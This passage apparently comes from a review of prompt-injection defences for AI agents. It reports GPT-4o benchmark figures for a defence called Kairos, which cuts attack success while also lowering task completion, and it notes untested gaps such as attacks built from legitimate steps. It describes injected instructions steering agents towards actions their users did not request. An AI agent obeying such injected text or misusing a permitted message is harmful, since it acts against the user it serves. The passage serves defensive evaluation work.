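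Holding effects reduced the agent's usefulness more in open-ended tasks, where it had to plan as it went. In a test of these tasks with GPT-4o, Kairos cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 55.5 to 37.1 per cent. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 per cent of their usefulness, while those that continued past two or more kept 62 per cent. The figures without a defence (37.8 and 55.5 per cent) come from the benchmark's own publication.

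All these tests used injected instructions that pushed the agent towards an action the user hadn't asked for. Hempel and colleagues point out that none of the benchmarks builds an attack from steps that are each legitimate. The tests also exclude harm caused only by the agent's written reply. The low attack rates are therefore little evidence that enforcement would stop an assistant from misusing a message it has permission to send.
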